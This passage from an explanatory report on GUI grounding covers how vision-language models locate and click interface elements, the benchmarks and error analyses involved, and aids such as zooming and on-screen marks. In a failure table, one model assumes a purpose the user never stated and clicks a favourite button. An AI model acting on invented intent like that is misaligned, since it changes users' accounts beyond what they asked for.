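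The classification depends on a detector and the original annotations, and both are sometimes wrong. Two people reviewed 100 clicks that the software had labelled as hits on the wrong element and confirmed 92 of them. The researchers also had Gemini 3.5 Flash check 500 such cases, and it classified the marked target as the only element that fitted the instruction in 94 percent of them. Errors at this rate would hardly change the strong pattern they found.

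All ten are small open-weight models, with seven or eight billion parameters. One of the better ones, GTA1-7B, missed about 700 of the 1,581 targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra misses about 115, and those errors may be of a different kind. The high share of icons among the PointerBench failures suggests that choosing the wrong element is still a problem for larger models, but that test didn't record what the wrong clicks hit.

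### Training against distractors

Models that choose the wrong element may improve if training shows them the right element alongside one they are likely to confuse with it. Ordinary training examples contain only the target. Zhang and colleagues ran two of the models on Click100K's training examples and kept those where both had clicked the same wrong element. Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked that the marked target was correct and the shared choice was wrong, which left 4,292 pairs of target and distractor. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary examples.

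Their training method, ConClick, uses the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For each visual token $i$, the method combines the attention it receives from the end of the prompt into a score $s_i$. A region $B$ that contains $n_B$ visual tokens then gets the score

$$S(B) = \log\left(\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i}\right).$$

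Training adds two penalties to the usual one for writing the wrong coordinates. With $B^+$ for the target, $B^-$ for the known distractor and $\mathcal{B}$ for a list of both plus up to three other high-scoring regions, they are

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log\frac{e^{S(B^+)}}{\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} e^{S(B)}}, \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,m + S(B^-) - S(B^+)}\right).$$

The first penalty is small when the target's score is well above all the others on the list. The second, $L_{\text{pair}}$, compares the target directly with the distractor and requires a lead of roughly the margin $m$, which the researchers set to 0.3. It falls from about 0.85 when the two scores are equal to about 0.17 when the target leads by 2.

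With this training, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 54.71 to 66.03 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 63.33 to 70.20 percent on OSWorld-G. The researchers also trained versions that left out parts of the method, which makes it possible to see where the gain on ScreenSpot-Pro came from. In this table, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100 percent, so it includes background clicks and any unusable answers:

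| Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Correct | On another element | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.71% | 33.84% | 11.45% |
| Coordinates only, random examples | 59.90% | 32.64% | 7.46% |
| Coordinates only, ConClick's examples | 62.43% | 32.26% | 5.31% |
| Coordinates and both new penalties | 66.03% | 30.30% | 3.67% |
| The same model with ReClick | 72.36% | 25.87% | 1.77% |

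Ordinary training on random examples produced nearly half of the 11-point gain. Part of that may be due to format, since the untrained model answered in pixels and the trained versions on a scale of 0 to 1000. The two new penalties account for 3.6 points. ConClick reduced clicks on wrong elements, the kind of error that inspired it, by only 3.5 points, while other errors fell by 7.8. On a model from another family, InternVL3.5-8B, the full method scored only about one point higher than training on random examples.

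ReClick, the procedure in the last row, needs no further training. It works as follows:

1. The model predicts a click from the full screenshot.
2. The software cuts out the area around that click, along with two of four larger, overlapping sections of the screen. It picks the two sections where the attention scores are highest.
3. It doubles the size of each crop, and the model predicts a click in each one.
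4. It scores the four candidates on how probable the model finds their coordinates when it looks at the other views, and on how close they are to one another. The candidate with the best combined score becomes the final click.

ReClick raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro to 72.36 percent and, unlike the training, removed more wrong-element clicks than other errors. When the researchers dropped the two larger sections and kept only the crop around the first click, accuracy was 66.29 percent, almost the same as without ReClick. Two candidates leave little to compare, but the result also fits the idea that the first click is often in the wrong part of the screen, where enlarging the area around it cannot help. By contrast, enlarging the area around the first guess doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score in early 2025.

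This zooming method needs up to four passes over images for every click. Other zooming methods also work on much stronger models. One reached 87.9 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro with GPT-5.5, according to a comparison in *MHVF* (2026).

### When a click outside the box is right

Box scoring accepts only one place to click for each instruction, but web pages often have several that work. In an online shop, a product's picture and its name usually open the same page. If the annotator drew the box around the name, a click on the picture counts as a miss.

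Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, graded clicks by their effects instead. Let $o(s,p)$ be the outcome of clicking point $p$ when the interface is in state $s$, and $o_b$ the outcome of clicking the marked target. The correct region is then every point with the same outcome,

$$E(s,b) = \{\,p : o(s,p) = o_b\,\}.$$

To find these outcomes, the researchers wrote a program that clicks a point in a real browser and compares the page before and after. It records whether the click opened a page, window or dialog, sent data, changed something visible, or did nothing. It blocks any request that would alter the site's data, so every click starts from the same state.

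They tried this on two websites of their own, one for sharing code (Gitea) and one for shopping (Oscar), with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. About one in five of the clicks that box scoring rejected on the code site had done what the instruction required, and about one in three on the shopping site. Accuracy rose by around two points for every model, for example from 82.3 to 84.3 percent for UI-Venus-1.5-8B on the code site.

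The gain came mainly from items where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing. On the 193 such items on the code site, the models scored between 28.5 and 35.2 percent when graded by the box and between 90.7 and 100 percent when graded by outcome. They had understood the instruction but picked another copy of the link. Grading by outcome still raised scores when the researchers replaced instructions that named the element's text with more natural requests, adding 6.2 to 8.4 points on the shop.

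Public tests that consist only of screenshots have no page to click, so Yuan and colleagues checked a sample of rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2 by eye. The clicks came from 11 models, and the reviewers did not know which model had made each one. About 14 percent of the rejected clicks on websites were right, compared with only about 1 percent of those on phones and desktops, where a control usually has a single place to click. Correcting these errors changed the models' overall scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

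That change is small, but so are most published improvements. Across 29 recent papers, the median gap on ScreenSpot-v2 between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size was 1.15 points. Chance can also produce a gap that large, since repeating the same training with a different random seed moved the score by up to 2.6 points. More training runs reduce that uncertainty but don't correct the undercount from box scoring. A one-point lead on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model grounds better than another, but neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the rise from 16 percent to more than 95.

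The finding also affects how to read the ConClick study. Some of the elements it counted as wrong may have been harmless duplicates of the target, and several models would tend to click the same duplicate. Such duplicates are rare in the desktop programs in ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, so the main pattern probably holds there. On websites, the true share of wrong-element clicks should be somewhat lower than the raw figure.

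### What one click leaves out

A single-click test doesn't measure planning. An item based on the earlier budget task would tell the model to click cell B7, so the model wouldn't have to work out that the 450 belongs there or remember to save the file afterwards. These tests also don't cover every difficulty of finding a target. Instructions that depend on spatial relations, such as "inside the Layers panel", cause errors of their own, which *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) studies separately.

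Better grounding helps with whole tasks. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each step on OSWorld and gave the clicking to Jedi-7B, a small model they had trained for grounding. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0 percent of the tasks, and the pair completed up to 27.0 percent. These scores don't measure how many of the remaining failures began with a bad click. Studies of recorded runs are better suited to that question.

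The tests also don't measure whether a model can recover from a wrong click, because the model never sees what its click did. Two models with the same click-point accuracy can therefore perform very differently on a long task if only one checks its work.

Finally, click-point accuracy doesn't measure the consequences of a miss. In the earlier invoice example, a click on "Pay now" could send money, while one on the white space beside it would probably do nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of clicks on wrong elements alongside accuracy, because a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B is more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.84 against 49.65 percent) but clicks wrong elements more often (38.20 against 33.02 percent). For work where a stray click could delete a file or send a payment, the less accurate model might be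 safer. The share of wrong-element clicks is still a crude measure, since it counts a click on a harmless menu the same as a click on a delete button.

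## Experiments that vary the screen or the instruction

An agent that clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details" may have misread the instruction, or it may have understood it and failed to find the right button. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors, but researchers can by running an item twice with one thing changed. If a model clicks a Submit button when the instruction names it but misses when the instruction calls it the button above the email field, the screenshot can't be the reason for the difference, because it was the same both times.

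Running each item in two versions also reveals effects that disappear in an average. If $b$ of $n$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{net loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

If a new colour scheme makes 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same, even though the model is clearly sensitive to colour.

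### One screen, two relations

GUI-Primitives (Jahin and Parvez, August 2026) tests whether models can find an element from its spatial relation to another. The instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element, called the anchor. One instruction might ask for the icon to the right of a "break debugger" icon, and the other for the icon to its left. The two instructions have different correct answers, so a model that always clicks the most prominent element can get at most one right.

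The test has 994 instructions, with 71 pairs for each of seven relations. In about half of the pairs, the wording also differs slightly, for instance in the verb, so the relation is not always the only change. Of the instructions, 290 use real desktop screenshots from UI-Vision, an older test of grounding. A program drew the screens for the other 704. These include every item on containment (one element inside another) and occlusion (one element partly covering another), because annotations of real screens rarely record those relations.

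Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models, at 31.3 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 26.5 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 22.0 percent. Five people judged a sample of the items, and their majority answer was right on 96.9 percent of the clear ones. Their task was easier, though, because they only had to choose between two marked boxes.

To find out what went wrong, Jahin and Parvez sorted every click by whether it landed on the correct element, on the other element of the pair, or outside both candidates. The table pools all 19 models, and the last column covers only the clicks that hit a candidate:

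| Relation | Correct element | Other candidate | Outside both | Correct, of clicks on a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 72.8% |
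| Inside or containing | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |

Containment has the lowest accuracy, and models seem not to understand either containment or occlusion. When a click hit one of the candidates in these items, it was right about half the time, as a random guess would be. In one pair, four leading models were told to click the fully visible Reset button and then the partly hidden one, and all four clicked the partly hidden button both times. These results come only from drawn screens, and the containment items reuse just four anchors, so the results may not carry over to real software.

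For directions and distances, by contrast, models rarely clicked either candidate, but when they did, they chose the correct one about nine times in ten. On the real screenshots, 96.2 percent of clicks fell outside both candidates (87.8 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7). Jahin and Parvez conclude that models mainly struggle to find the candidates and seldom confuse left with right.

That conclusion holds for reversed directions, but a click outside both candidates can still be an error about the relation, because the model may have found the anchor without applying it. When the instruction asked for the element above "replace", for example, Opus clicked the replace button itself. Clicks on or near the anchor made up 28 percent of Opus's failures on two-way relations and 21 percent of GPT-5's.

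Older general models also struggle with the real screenshots when no special relation is involved. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 1.4 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8.3 percent on UI-Vision's own instructions. Newer models do far better, with ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, which was not among the 19, scoring 62.0 percent in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). Much of the failure on real screens in GUI-Primitives therefore probably comes from ordinary trouble with small, crowded targets.

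One of two weaker arguments Jahin and Parvez also make is that most misses on the drawn screens were only slightly imprecise, because 62 to 76 percent of clicks by seven of the models fell within two target diagonals of the target's centre. But the drawn targets are large, with a median size of 1.3 percent of the image. For a square target of that size, a circle with a radius of two diagonals covers about a third of the screen, so many poorly aimed clicks would also land inside it.

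The paper also reports that models get both halves of a pair right less often than their accuracy would predict. If its answers were independent, a model with accuracy $x$ should get both right with probability $x^2$. The paper treats the shortfall as a sign that the relation word confuses the models. Some of the shortfall would appear anyway, because 15 of the 19 models do better on "left of" than on "right of". For example, a model that gets 30 percent of one and 10 percent of the other right has an average accuracy of 20 percent, which predicts that it will get 4 percent of pairs right. Independent answers would give 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent.

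Jahin and Parvez also ran ten of the models on ScreenSpot-Pro and compared the two rankings. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.74. For ten models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{10\,(10^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of 0.74 means that a model typically moved about two places. With so few models the estimate is very loose, and its confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.98. The result supports the modest claim that models good at one test tend to be good at the other. It can't establish that spatial skill leads to better grounding, since sharper vision or more practice with interfaces would raise both scores.

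### Changing the page and the wording

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, April 2026) varied the page and the instruction separately. It drew 390 steps from saved web pages, which a browser can display again with changes. One version gave the page a new visual theme and shuffled its buttons, another zoomed it out to 70 percent, and a third shrank the text. Each page had a direct instruction that named the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one that gave the target's direction from the nearest control, such as the button above "Email".

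All three models have seven billion parameters and share one origin. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the same model after extra training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful clicks. Differences between them must therefore come from their later training. Averaged over runs with and without written reasoning, they scored as follows:

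| Model | Named target | Described by direction | Named, 70% zoom | By direction, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

Changing the instruction's wording affected accuracy far more than changing the page's appearance. Describing the target by direction lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points, while zooming out lowered it by 3 to 8. Restyling and smaller text had little effect on average accuracy, but they changed many individual answers. Over 4,680 comparisons for each kind of change, zooming out made 485 correct answers wrong and 241 wrong answers correct, a flip rate of 15.5 percent and a net loss of 5.2 percent. Restyling made 378 correct answers wrong and 320 wrong answers correct, a flip rate of 14.9 percent and a net loss of 1.2 percent. The experiment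 did not include a trivial change for comparison, such as moving the page by one pixel, so it is hard to tell how much of this flipping is ordinary instability.

Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom effect to memorised positions. They saw models click where the target had been before the page shrank, which suggests memorisation. But zooming out to 70 percent also halves every target's area, so the same small error in aim misses more often even without memorisation.

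Written reasoning had mixed effects. It helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS with relational instructions, and for UI-TARS it narrowed the gap between named and described targets from 63.3 to 48.7 points. On direct instructions, reasoning tended to hurt performance. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition, perhaps because it was trained to answer with only coordinates. Wang and colleagues also had to borrow GTA1's reasoning prompt from UI-TARS, so an unsuitable prompt may have contributed.

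They take the gains as evidence that the picture contains the necessary information and that the models need help extracting it. Jahin and Parvez had less success with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A prompt that named the relation and asked for step-by-step reasoning raised its score on GUI-Primitives by 0.5 points, which is well within chance. The model named the relation correctly in its reasoning but still wrote the wrong coordinates.

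### What the failures looked like

Wang and colleagues read through a selection of failed answers and sorted them into eight types:

| Type of failure | Instruction | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Right element, wrong point | Click the "Done" button | Chose the button but clicked the wrong part of the area |
| Invented coordinates | Click "Notifications" | Described its place in the sidebar correctly, then clicked elsewhere |
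| Misread direction | Click the link to the left of "Side effects" | Clicked a link to the right |
| Invented user intent | Click the button above "May 17th 2023" | Chose a heart-shaped button in order to save a cooking activity to favourites |
| Misinterpreted instruction | Click "Egypt" | Decided to click the dropdown arrow beside the word |
| Matching text only | Click the "First Name" textbox | Clicked the label instead of the field below it |
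| Visual confusion | Type in the search box | Mistook a pale button with faint text for the box |
| Misleading reasoning | Click the "Verizon" image | Wrote that it was at the bottom of a section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen |

Some of these failures need different fixes even though they receive the same score. A model that picks the right button but clicks its edge needs better clicking accuracy. In the "Notifications" case, the model described the item as being between two others in the sidebar, and better accuracy would help only if its coordinates were based on that description. With the heart-shaped button, the model assumed a purpose that the user never mentioned. On a real account, an agent that does this could change something the user didn't want changed.

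The types overlap, however. In the "Side effects" example, the model's reasoning correctly named the link to the left, "Interactions", but the model then clicked to the right, which could just as well count as invented coordinates. The "First Name" click may not be a mistake, because on many web forms clicking a label puts the cursor in its field. Grading by outcome, as Yuan and colleagues did, would settle such cases. Wang and colleagues give no counts for the types, so the examples show that these errors occur but give little evidence of which matters most.

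### Familiar wording and layout, or the picture?

Wang and colleagues propose that models rely on static cues, such as an element's usual position or shape, and understand little about how elements relate to one another. A stronger version of this claim is that familiar wording and layout influence these models more than the picture does.

Interface training improved UI-TARS on named targets but lowered its accuracy on described ones from 45.0 to 35.0 percent. This is the best evidence about wording in these results. Both changes would be expected if the training examples mostly named their targets and taught the model to match names with labels.

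Rewording an instruction causes few errors if it still gives the target's name or appearance, but leaving those out causes many more. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 elements from Windows screens, with about 17 descriptions of each element. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed the target with 20.6 percent of these descriptions. When the researchers took the clearest descriptions and added typing errors, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased them, it missed with only 2.5 percent. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's Operator, the only commercial agent tested, were 13.5 and 3.0 percent. Accuracy fell as descriptions relied less on an element's appearance and more on its position.

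An obvious alternative explanation is that relational instructions take more steps to follow. To click the button above "Email", a model has to find "Email" and then pick the right control above it, whereas to click "Submit" it only has to find one word. Even a model that used the picture faithfully would make more errors on the relational instructions. Some descriptions may also fit more than one element. Wang and colleagues checked their items by hand for ambiguity, but they didn't measure how often people find the target from the relational instructions.

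The evidence on layout is stronger because one experiment avoids the problem with zooming. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pasted the same icons at 1,600 positions on ten large screenshots and asked five open models to click them. The icon's size and the instruction stayed the same, so only position could explain a consistent difference in accuracy. Every model had "blind zones" where its accuracy dropped, and the zones differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were weak towards the right.

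The same zones predicted errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, where accuracy was on average 11.3 points lower for targets inside a model's worst fifth of the screen. The researchers then shifted those screenshots sideways or up and down, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't move a target across a zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than one point, so damage to the layout can't explain the larger changes.

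Uneven training is a likely source of blind zones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out one patch of the screen, it scored 77.4 percent on a test that covered the whole screen. When they left out a vertical or horizontal band instead, it scored about 95 percent. Menus and toolbars tend to occupy the same places in real software, so ordinary training data probably has similar gaps.

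Qwen2.5-VL-7B does use the screenshot. When Jahin and Parvez replaced it with a blank screen and kept the instruction, the model's accuracy fell from 22.0 to 6.5 percent. Accuracy was 14.8 percent with the screenshot from another item about the same relation, and 16.7 percent with a heavily blurred version of the right screenshot. The model kept two-thirds of its accuracy with the wrong screenshot, but that is weak evidence that it mostly guesses from layout, because most items use drawn screens with the same toolbar, sidebar and grid. The wrong screenshot may often have had a similar element in nearly the same place.

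Habits learned in training clearly affect where these models click, but the evidence doesn't show that those habits outweigh what is in the screenshot. The two main experiments found biases in opposite directions. Most models in GUI-Primitives did better with "left of", whereas those in GUI-Perturbed did better with "right". A general preference for the left side of the screen would not produce both results.

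More training may reduce the weakness, but the kind of training matters. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS further on 6,500 and then about 25,000 altered pages, adjusting only a tiny share of its parameters, and its average accuracy fell. They think GTA1's much better score on relational instructions suggests that reinforcement learning teaches spatial relations more effectively. But GTA1's training data also included UI-Vision, which *GroundGUI* (2026) notes has spatial instructions, so the improvement could have come from the examples instead of the method.

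### Whether the largest models share the problem

GUI-Perturbed tested no leading commercial model. GUI-Primitives included large ones, which Jahin and Parvez queried in May 2026. The strongest were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Neither paper covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Both test single clicks on still screenshots, so they don't cover disruptions during a live task.

Other tests suggest that newer models handle some spatial instructions well. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that Astra scored above 75 percent on all three parts of RefSpatial, a test of spatial pointing for robots. RefSpatial uses scenes of objects, though, not rows of similar icons.

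PointerBench allows a closer comparison, because some of its spreadsheet tasks give a cell's position relative to another cell. Sacco and colleagues found that UI-Venus-2-9B, a small specialised model, got 3.0 percent of these right, although it hit at least 89 percent of ordinary cells and headers. Claude Opus 5 missed only six of all 500 spreadsheet tasks, so it missed at most six of the relative ones. Small models' poor results on relative positions are therefore a poor guide to what the largest models can do. However, spatial relations are unusually easy to apply in a spreadsheet, because its rows and columns have labels. A model can work out that the cell two columns to the right of B7 is D7 and then look for D7, which it can't do with a toolbar full of unlabelled icons.

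## Experiments that give the model help in finding the target

Another way to find out why a model misses is to help it with one part of the task and see which errors disappear. Researchers have let a person find the button, drawn numbers on the buttons, enlarged part of the screenshot, and replaced written coordinates with a more direct way of pointing. If an error disappears, the model probably lacked whatever the help supplied. That conclusion is less certain if the help also changed other things, because the same help can then make up for different weaknesses.

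### A person finds the button

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, January 2024) is an early experiment of this kind, from a time when general models could not yet give usable coordinates. It introduced SeeAct, a web agent that divides each step into two stages. GPT-4V first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as moving the pointer over the "Find Your Truck" button and clicking. A second stage then matches that description to an element in the page's code, so GPT-4V never has to write coordinates.

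The researchers compared four versions of the second stage. In the first, GPT-4V states the element's text and type, and a program searches the code for a match. In two others, a small ranking model picks out the 50 likeliest elements and GPT-4V chooses among them, either from a list of their code or from labelled boxes drawn on the screenshot. In the fourth, a person reads the description and picks the element. The table gives the share of steps on saved web pages in which both the element and the operation were right, with 30 tasks in each column:

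| How the agent finds the element | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for its text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Labelled boxes on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choice from a list of code | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person picks it | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where an agent can take any route that works. SeeAct completed 37.8 percent of them using the list of code and 51.1 percent when a person picked the elements. The gap was wider on longer tasks because a wrong click also spoils later steps. They concluded that GPT-4V could already plan many web tasks and that grounding was a major bottleneck. Much of the later work on interfaces started from the same view.

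The live results support that view less well than the saved pages do. SeeAct completed 34 of the 90 tasks when it chose elements from the list and 46 when a person located them. The person's help removed 12 of the 56 failures, and the other 44 tasks failed even though the person had located every element. The person may also have done more than locate elements, since someone who reads "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons will usually pick the sensible one. Some of the gap may also come from the ranking model, because GPT-4V couldn't choose an element that was missing from the list of 50.

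The best later models give accurate coordinates even on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a person correcting their clicks would have far fewer to fix. The SeeAct result came from a model that could plan actions but not locate their targets, so it is poor evidence about models that can do both.

### Numbers drawn on the screen

Labelled boxes are a form of Set-of-Mark prompting. Software divides an image into regions and draws a number on each, the model answers with a number, and the software looks up where that region is. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) used this method to have GPT-4V pick out objects in photographs. Replacing the software's regions with correct ones raised the average overlap between GPT-4V's answers and the right regions by 14.5 points. Most of the remaining failures came from ambiguous or incorrect annotations.

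Interfaces turned out to be harder to mark. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, wrote software that works from the screenshot alone, so it can also mark programs whose code isn't available:

1. A detector trained on web pages draws boxes around icons and buttons, and a text reader draws boxes around words.
2. The software merges the two sets, removes boxes that overlap almost completely, and puts a number beside each remaining box.
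3. A second model writes a short description of what each icon does.
4. GPT-4V receives the marked screenshot and the list of descriptions, and answers with a number. The click goes to the centre of that box.

With this help, GPT-4V's accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 16.2 to 73.0 percent. A simpler version with a general-purpose detector and no descriptions reached 58.4 percent, so most of the gain came from letting GPT-4V choose a box instead of writing coordinates. GPT-4V must often have recognised the target without being able to give its coordinates.

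Marks also add errors of their own. If $d$ is the share of targets that receive a usable box, and $s$ is the share of those for which the model names the right number, then

$$\text{accuracy} = d \cdot s.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $s = 0.95$, accuracy is 85.5 percent. That would be a huge improvement for GPT-4V, but worse than the result of a model that hits 93 percent of the same targets unaided.

Missing and badly drawn boxes lower $d$. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V had described the right action but picked the wrong box. In 54 of them the target had no box or no label, and GPT-4V made up a label instead of answering that there was none. In one OmniParser failure, the link "MORE" sat inside a larger box of text, so a click on the centre of the box missed it. Boxes taken from the accessibility tree are also unreliable. When Xie and colleagues used them as marks for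 OSWorld, some were misleading, depending on how well each program supported the tree.

Crowded screens lower $s$. In the other 46 SeeAct errors, GPT-4V found the target's box but connected it with the wrong label. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of crowding on 112 tasks. Without descriptions, GPT-4V named the right number in 91.3 percent of tasks on screens with fewer than 10 boxes and 62.0 percent on screens with more than 40. Descriptions raised these figures to 100 and 90.0 percent. So GPT-4V's main trouble on crowded screens was working out what the icons meant or which number belonged to which icon.

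Descriptions don't always help. Asked to turn on the 7:30 alarm in a screenshot of seven alarms with identical switches, GPT-4V chose the wrong switch. In another case, the describing model was given a three-dot icon without the surrounding page and described it as a loading indicator, but the icon opened a menu with more information.

Marks also work only if the model can read them. *Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) reports that, on general images, they usually lowered the accuracy of open models built on LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. This is probably because these models are much worse than GPT-4V at reading text in images.

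### Enlarging part of the screen

Another explanation for missed clicks is that lost resolution leaves the model with too little detail about small targets. If so, enlarging the right part of the screen should prevent the misses.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zoom in, Click out*, tested this without any further training. Their method, ZoomClick, first asks the model for a click on the full screenshot and on each of its four quarters. If one of the quarter predictions lies close to the full-screen prediction, it becomes the starting point. Otherwise, the full-screen prediction does. The software then crops the screenshot around that point and asks again, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of rounds or a minimum crop size. These are the results on two tests:

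| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | With zoom | UI-Vision | With zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.0% | 72.1% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.3% | 65.7% | 25.1% | 34.0% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 61.4% | 73.1% | 36.8% | 42.5% |

The gains on ScreenSpot-Pro are strong evidence that these models miss many small targets they could otherwise find. Zooming raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 24.0 to 48.8 percent on icons and from 72.6 to 86.5 percent on text. This removed about half of the text misses but only a third of the icon misses. Many icons evidently remain hard to find even when they are large enough to see, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that models don't know what specialised icons mean.

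Zooming in further hardly helped. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 71.3 percent at the second level of zoom, 72.1 percent at the third and 71.8 percent at the fourth. If the targets were still too small, the later levels should have raised the score. The same model gained only 2.6 points on UI-Vision, so most of its errors there must have another cause.

Zooming can also remove information that the model needs, because a tight crop cuts off the menus and labels that help to identify an icon. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.3 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro when every crop was at least 1,024 pixels wide and high, but 65.2 percent with no minimum crop size. When targets are already large, enlarging them does nothing to make up for the lost context. In *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, zooming lowered one model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, which has large targets, from 90.4 to 84.7 percent.

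Even when cropping helps, it doesn't isolate the effect of lost resolution, because it also removes most of the wrong elements the model might have chosen. Cropping makes click errors smaller too, because the same error in the image covers a shorter distance on the real screen.

*Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* gives some idea of how much narrowing the search helps without enlarging the image. Its model, ReLaViS, processes the screenshot once and then searches in four steps. At each step it weights the visual tokens and uses their weighted average as its next input. Its training examples go from the whole screen to groups of neighbouring elements and then to the target. ReLaViS scored 56.3 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro without ever receiving an enlarged image, compared with 53.2 percent for a one-step version trained on the same data. Adding zoom to the one-step version raised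 its score to 62.3 percent. Narrowing the search therefore accounts for some of the gain from zooming, but probably not most of it.

Zooming in helps little when a model can't give coordinates reliably. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro items that were easy for UI-Venus-72B. GPT-5 hit the target on 2.2 percent of them at first and on at most 14.8 percent with zooming. Confusion over the coordinate format, as with Gemini on PointerBench, may partly explain such low scores, but a lack of visible detail can't be the main reason.

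### Pointing without writing coordinates

*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) argues that models that write coordinates as text click inconsistently and need a lot of training data because nothing in them explicitly links a position in the image to a number. *GUI-Actor* (2025) adds two objections. Training usually treats a single point as correct, even though clicking anywhere on a button would work. Coordinates are also much finer than the image patches the model derives them from.

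GUI-Actor therefore removes the digits. The model writes a special marker where the coordinates would normally go, and a small added network compares the marker with every patch of the screenshot. The network turns the model's internal state at the marker into a list of $d$ numbers, $z$, and each of the $M$ patches into a list of the same length, $z_i$. Patch $i$ then receives the attention

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,z \cdot z_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\,z \cdot z_j/\sqrt{d}}},$$

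so patches whose lists resemble the marker's receive the most. In training, every patch that overlaps the target counts as correct. The click goes to the region with the most attention.

To test the claim about digits fairly, the two methods need the same base model and the same training data. GUI-Actor made such a comparison with Qwen2-VL-7B in 2025, and the ReLaViS researchers made another with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B in October 2026:

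| Base model | Test | Written coordinates | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 46.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-G, reworded | 59.6% | 59.3% |

Writing coordinates seems to cause misses on large, crowded screens but makes little difference on ordinary ones. The gap on ScreenSpot-Pro shrank from 25 points in the first comparison to 7 in the second, so much of the original disadvantage probably came from the older model or its training. How a model learns to write coordinates also matters. InfiGUI-G1-7B, which also builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 51.9 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro with written coordinates after training on 44,000 examples, while GUI-Actor scored 44.6 percent on the same base model after training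 on 9.6 million.

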